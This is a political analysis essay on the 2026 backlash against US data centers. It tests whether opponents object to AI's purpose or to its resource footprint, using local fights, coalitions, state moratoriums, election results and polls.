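Where opponents live is weak evidence of whether they object to AI's purpose or its resource footprint, because a data center can raise electricity bills far from its site. Their demands are better evidence, since a group that calls for a moratorium usually has to say what would end it. Anyone who derives these predictions now knows much of what has happened, so a correct prediction counts for less than it would have as a forecast in 2024.

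### Neighbors, farmers and environmental groups

Most of the organized opposition is local. By June 2026, more than 800 groups in 49 states were fighting about 1,500 planned data centers, according to Teirstein and Yoder's *America’s data center backlash is bipartisan*.

Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes one such fight in Howell Township, Michigan. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning commission meeting that normally draws about three. More than 100 spoke against a data center reportedly meant for Meta, and almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. The township paused data center development for six months, and the developer later withdrew.

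Farm groups want a say over what happens to farmland. The Missouri Farm Bureau, for example, has argued that rural voices must govern data center expansion there, according to The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers*. The essay argues that local coalitions hold together, even when their members agree on little else, because the members believe that the people who live with a decision should make it. That principle could apply equally to a landfill, so it doesn't depend on AI.

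Some local groups are fighting data centers that have little to do with AI companies. In Lee County, North Carolina, nearly 200 residents packed a meeting to demand a moratorium on a data center that would burn fracked gas to mine cryptocurrency. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that residents of Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, are fighting a project by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Neither is a technology company, though some residents may object to Los Alamos because it designs nuclear weapons.

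Many factories that make servers and electrical gear for data centers face virtually no opposition, according to a *Wired* report cited by Understanding AI. This is further evidence against the purpose explanation, because someone who wanted to stop AI would have good reason to block a server factory. Neighbors seem to judge it as they would any other factory, and they may also welcome it because it employs more people than a data center does.

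Environmental groups mostly ask for better terms. Earthjustice (2026) wants data centers to pay for their own energy and opposes new fossil-fuel plants to power them. Climate Power's pollsters at Global Strategy Group advised pushing for data centers that run on wind and solar. Food and Water Watch has gone further and campaigned for New York's moratorium. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that Black environmental organizers have been fighting over pollution and utility costs for years.

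Even these campaigners talk about more than the footprint. Alex Beauchamp of Food and Water Watch told Teirstein and Yoder that nobody can name the head of Exxon Mobil, whereas the heads of technology companies are "actual villains to a lot of people". That is an objection to who runs data centers and who gains from them, and a cleaner power supply wouldn't remove it.

### Unions and the populist left

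A union's position depends on its members' work. Construction unions generally favor data centers because their members build them. When Google announced a $15 billion data center in rural Missouri, the White House promoted its potential for "thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent jobs", according to Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium*.

Unions whose members fear replacement have focused on contracts. After strikes in 2023, Hollywood actors won control over digital replicas of themselves, and writers won a rule that studios can't replace them with AI. Neither deal required anyone to stop building data centers. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest US labor federation, probably couldn't give a clear answer about what should happen with AI policy. The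 federation's members can include both actors who fear digital replicas and electricians who wire data centers.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have tried to give all these groups a common demand. On March 25, 2026, they introduced a bill to ban data center construction nationwide until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that includes protections for workers, consumers and the environment. Sanders said AI would affect the economy, democracy, privacy, emotional well-being and "even our very survival".

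The bill fits the purpose explanation because a company couldn't end the ban by installing quieter fans or paying for a substation. It had little chance of becoming law while Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. Its framing may also drive away allies. The New Republic's essay warns that rural conservatives fighting for local control could come to see a bill about labor and redistribution as "someone else's cause".

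### The populist right, churches and parents

Conservatives have formed their own movement. Humans First, an activist group, planned protests against data centers on July 18, 2026, in states from Alabama to Wyoming, according to The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement*. Its chair, Amy Kremer, who founded Women for Trump, says AI "could wipe us off the face of the planet". The former congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene supports the group.

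In May, Kremer signed an open letter with the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and others, thanking the president for considering an order to vet dangerous frontier models before their release. So the group protests against buildings, but its leaders also want the models controlled, which is an objection to purpose.

AI safety advocates helped create this alliance. The writer Jordan Schachtel, a supporter of the AI industry, reported that a few effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) had fostered Humans First to reach conservatives and then handed it over to them. Elon Musk and the White House adviser David Sacks praised the article. The New Republic considers this ordinary coalition-building, and Schachtel concedes that the conservatives' worries may be genuine. Humans First is therefore better evidence that people with different fears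 can work together than that fear of AI spread to conservatives on its own.

An earlier alliance is stronger evidence for the purpose explanation. In 2025, Republican leaders tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf lists Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives, Bannon and Greene among the opponents. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Nobody was proposing to build anything, so a resource footprint can't explain the alliance. But some of the opponents, including 17 Republican governors, were defending states' powers and did not want to slow AI down.

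Parents' and religious groups have concerns that a moratorium on new data centers would do little to address. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former teacher, opposed the provision because it would have undone state laws protecting children. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son took his own life, alleging that a chatbot had encouraged him. A moratorium would not affect a chatbot running in an existing data center.

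Religious critics disagree about how strongly to oppose AI. Joe Allen, who works with Bannon on his podcast, calls the attempt to build something greater than the human mind "blasphemous". A group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in 2025 urged caution but said they wanted AI to accelerate "responsibly", not slow down.

### AI safety advocates

The people most worried about extinction are few, and until recently most of them worked through research and private persuasion. On March 21, 2026, about 200 people marched in San Francisco in what Understanding AI calls the largest AI safety protest in US history. They wanted each AI company to commit to pausing development if all the others did too. The main organizer, Michaël Trazzi, said the aim was to reach Anthropic employees who had expected the company to be careful, not to gather the biggest possible crowd.

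With such small numbers, safety advocates need allies, and some now campaign on other people's complaints. ARI, a group that promotes AI safeguards, tested a "Data Center Bill of Rights" in its *National Tracking Poll #2607091* (2026). The proposal would give communities a say in the process, transparent agreements and affordable electricity. 73% of voters supported it, though none of these rights limits what AI companies may build. In another question, only 24% chose to stop a project from being built.

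Safety groups have found it harder to work with the left. In February, the safety group Pause AI held a protest in Britain with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears that AI could cause human extinction, complained that it felt like a generic protest against big technology companies.

AI safety advocates and data center opponents have also backed rival candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against Representative Valerie Foushee, whose supporters included a political committee led by the safety advocate Brad Carson. Foushee won narrowly. Heatmap describes Foushee as backed by AI companies and Allam as the more vocal critic of local data centers.

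### Who wants the data centers built

Supporters include construction unions, the companies themselves, and officials who fear losing to China. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Democratic Senator John Fetterman have argued that a moratorium would surrender America's lead.

Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates friendly to AI, started with $140 million. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that its contributions include $50 million each from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Employees of AI companies have set up a much smaller committee, the Guardrails Alliance, which collects small donations and campaigns for more oversight.

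The industry is also divided over regulation. In a New York congressional primary, committees linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions on opposite sides of the AI safety debate. Both companies need data centers, so they can disagree about safety rules without disagreeing about data center construction.

### Pauses in Maine, New York and Texas

In the spring of 2026, Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on large data centers, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it.

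New York's legislature then passed a one-year moratorium, and Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, decided to act on her own (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). On July 14 she signed an order that pauses state environmental permits for up to a year. The order covers new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*).

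King (2026) reported in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* that Hochul said progress shouldn't bring higher bills, depleted water or noise. During the moratorium, the state would write rules to protect electricity customers and the environment, and create a framework for investment in host communities. Hochul also promised to seek to repeal sales tax exemptions for very large data centers (Office of Governor Kathy Hochul, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*).

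New York's order sets terms on which construction could resume, and they concern the footprint and who benefits, not what AI does. The order covers a smaller area than the Sanders bill, but the more important difference is that a developer could satisfy the order by paying its share of the costs, while under the Sanders bill it would have to wait for AI legislation.

Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican and firm Trump supporter, issued an order that temporarily halts about 1,800 data center projects, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics*. The order also ended some tax incentives and aimed to curb water and energy use. Abbott's demands, too, concern resources and costs.

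Other governors hesitated to copy New York, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026), but by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker announced a pause in data center tax breaks. In October, Oregon's governor asked the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* describes as a de facto moratorium.

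Some places now restrict data centers before anyone has proposed one, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). This fits the prediction that opposition based on purpose will spread beyond particular sites. But officials who have watched a neighboring county struggle with a huge project may also want rules on water and noise before a developer arrives.

### The November 2026 elections

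On November 3, voters decided 41 local measures about data centers, and 40 of the results went against data centers. Arria (2026), in *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser*, writes that voters approved 40 measures restricting them, but that isn't quite right. Some of the 40 were proposals in favor of data centers that voters rejected, including one in Nevada and advisory questions in Illinois and New Jersey, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. (Arria and Ruddock count 13 states with measures.)

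Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote. In Edgewater, Florida, 77% of voters approved a restriction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments, including data centers.

Places that vote on data centers are not typical, since opponents have often organized to get the question on the ballot. But the Ohio results probably reflect wider opinion. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction.

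The wording of the measures doesn't show whether voters objected to the data centers' purpose or their footprint. The Ohio communities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. That rule limits footprint, but it would also keep out most AI data centers and allow most conventional ones, because AI data centers are usually much larger. Voters could have supported it for either reason. Granville, Urbana and three other Ohio communities banned data centers altogether, so developers there have no terms to negotiate.

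Candidates who had called for pauses also won, including the incoming governors of Texas (Gina Hinojosa), Georgia (Keisha Lance Bottoms) and Maine (Hannah Pingree). Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, adds Ohio's new governor. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Democrats took control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, after a campaign in which electricity bills were a major issue.

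We can't tell how many of these victories depended on data centers. Democrats did well across the country, and voters also cared about the cost of living, corruption and immigration enforcement. The local measures are better evidence because they were directly about data centers.

According to Ruddock, organizations linked to Leading the Future spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona with little visible effect. But some of the candidates they supported might have lost by more without the advertising.

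Some Democrats have already shifted their opposition from data centres to the companies behind them. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

On December 2, after the election, New York lawmakers, upstate residents and environmental advocates were still pressing Hochul to sign a bill with tougher regulations, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

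### A widening gap between the parties

Opposition crosses party lines, but Democrats have turned against data centers faster. Long and Blaeser (2026) report in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* that attitudes became more polarized in the first half of 2026. The table combines opposition figures from the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* (2026) with support figures from BTW Media. The question was about a data center within three miles of the respondent's home.

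| 2024 vote | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kamala Harris | 36% support, 33% oppose (net +3) | 22% support, 53% oppose (net −31) |
| Donald Trump | 45% support, 26% oppose (net +19) | 34% support, 33% oppose (net +1) |

The gap in net support doubled from 16 points to 32. Trump's support for the industry is a more likely cause than the data centers' footprint, since Democrats were already much less willing to support data centers when a pollster mentioned him. Most planned data centers are in rural areas, where Republicans tend to do well, so if footprint were the cause, we might expect Republicans to have become the stronger opponents.

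The gap is also not evidence that Democrats object to AI more than Republicans do, because a dispute that began over footprint can become partisan. Beauchamp remembers Republicans worrying about fracking's noise and its effects on water before New York banned it in 2014. Industry lobbyists and Republican officials then presented opposition to fracking as an attack on energy and workers. Fracking gradually became a partisan issue, and only five states ban it today.

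Opposition to data centers still crosses party lines. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 54% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats opposed a data center in their area. In Heatmap's May poll, 55% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats supported a national moratorium. Teirstein and Yoder cite another survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans opposed local data centers, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans.

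Politicians in both parties have found ways to use the issue. Michael Franz, who studies political advertising, told MPR News (2026) that Democrats can raise environmental concerns while Republicans can attack big corporations. Byron Donalds, the Republican nominee for governor of Florida, spent more than $2 million on a primary ad promising to protect the state from data centers that raise electricity rates, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

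A dispute in Arizona shows how a local decision can become a partisan one. On November 19, Attorney General Kris Mayes, a Democrat, urged Cochise County to postpone a decision on a data center planned by Musk's SpaceX, citing the amount of power the center would need. The county's board of supervisors accused her of using her office to interfere in local zoning and of acting on her support for a statewide moratorium. The county leans Republican, but Heatmap rates it at high risk of opposition to data centers, so the board's reply may not reflect what residents want.

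### Would stopping construction give anyone control over AI?

The case for using data centers as leverage is that AI companies can't expand without land, power and permits, and state and local officials can refuse all three. If officials block construction, a company that wants to resume building has a reason to accept AI laws it would otherwise fight. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* argues that a moratorium is the only leverage available for bringing AI under democratic control, not the end goal.

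This strategy also gives people with different fears a shared demand. Neighbors would get a pause in construction, while unions, parents and safety advocates would get time to negotiate over AI. They wouldn't have to agree first on which AI laws they want.

The strategy works only if a moratorium holds back enough computing power to matter. Local bans had delayed only three projects, with a combined 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027, so at a steady rate, 2.3 gigawatts would be about three weeks of new capacity.

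This figure understates the effect of opposition, because projects can be stopped without a ban. Brookings reports that opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. But a developer may build a project somewhere else. After withdrawing a proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, one developer planned a similar data center about 100 miles away in Stokes County. OpenAI has also announced a one-gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates, where American voters have no say.

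A national moratorium would keep companies from moving to another state, but not from moving abroad. It would also leave existing data centers running, and companies could keep improving the models they train there. The moratorium might therefore slow frontier AI without stopping it.

The other requirement is that officials hold out for AI laws. New York could lift its pause once it has rules on bills, water and community benefits, even if no AI law has changed. Residents who wanted those protections would have them, but safety advocates would have lost their leverage. An alliance is easier to form if it doesn't settle its demands in advance, but a company can then split it more easily with a good offer.

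Safety advocates face a more immediate problem, because some of them believe their allies' complaints about water are greatly exaggerated, as Understanding AI also argues. Advocates who repeat the complaints may lose credibility with the experts and AI company employees they hope to persuade, but correcting the complaints may offend the people who fill the hearings.

Many critics of the industry distrust safety advocates in turn. Merchant said that Sanders's remarks about human survival were "alienating among certain people on the labor left", some of whom think companies exaggerate how fast AI is improving. The investor Roger McNamee told Woolf that companies began talking about extinction because they had to make AI look revolutionary to raise trillions of dollars, and people who believe this will see warnings about superintelligence as advertising.

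Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) share some of this suspicion in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026). They think much of the companies' talk about safety is marketing and that the greatest danger is the concentration of wealth and power in a few firms.

Schneier and Sanders support communities that weigh a data center's costs and benefits, but warn that the companies may prefer a fight over data centers. The companies can do without many of the data centers they propose, and they can overcome opposition to the projects they care about most, as they did in Saline Township. Meanwhile, they can try to take over work in software, law, education and medicine with less resistance. Schneier and Sanders want states to regulate and tax AI. They also want limits on corporate money in politics and AI systems under public control. They see opposition to data centers as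 a starting point for these changes.

They offer no direct evidence that the fight over data centers distracts people from these issues. The Annenberg surveys suggest that it doesn't, since demand for AI regulation held steady while opposition to local data centers rose. The warning about distraction is more persuasive when applied to officials, since the New York and Texas pauses address electricity and water but not the companies' power over other industries.

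### How the predictions have done

| Prediction | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Footprint:** opponents live near sites | Failed | Majorities in both parties support a national moratorium |
| **Footprint:** people join whatever their politics | Met | Local groups are diverse, though the partisan gap is growing |
| **Footprint:** opponents bargain over terms | Met | New York, Texas and most environmental groups set conditions |
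| **Footprint:** opposition fades when a project moves or pays | Untested | Nobody has followed the same opponents afterward |
| **Purpose:** opposition spreads far from sites | Met | Support for a moratorium is national |
| **Purpose:** groups with different fears join | Met | The 99–1 Senate vote and Humans First |
| **Purpose:** allies split over what to demand | Met | Safety advocates and the left have backed rival candidates |
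| **Purpose:** opposition outlasts concessions | Untested | Protests continued in Tucson and Saline Township, but nobody measured how many people changed their minds |

The failed prediction only slightly weakens the footprint explanation, because distant customers' bills may also be affected. Heatmap also found that rural voters were almost ten points more likely than others to support a moratorium, which we would expect if concern were highest where the most construction is planned.

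Two of the predictions that the purpose explanation got right were also easy to meet. Almost any large movement contains people who have different fears and disagree about what to demand, and the opponents of fracking would have met both predictions. The Senate vote is stronger evidence because the alliance formed around AI regulation, with no building involved.

New York could provide the missing test when its pause ends, by July 2027 at the latest. The test would require the state to make data centers pay for their own power and to limit their water use and noise. If opponents mainly care about the footprint, local opposition should then fall compared with similar states that have no such rules. If they mainly care about AI, they are likely to ask for another pause.
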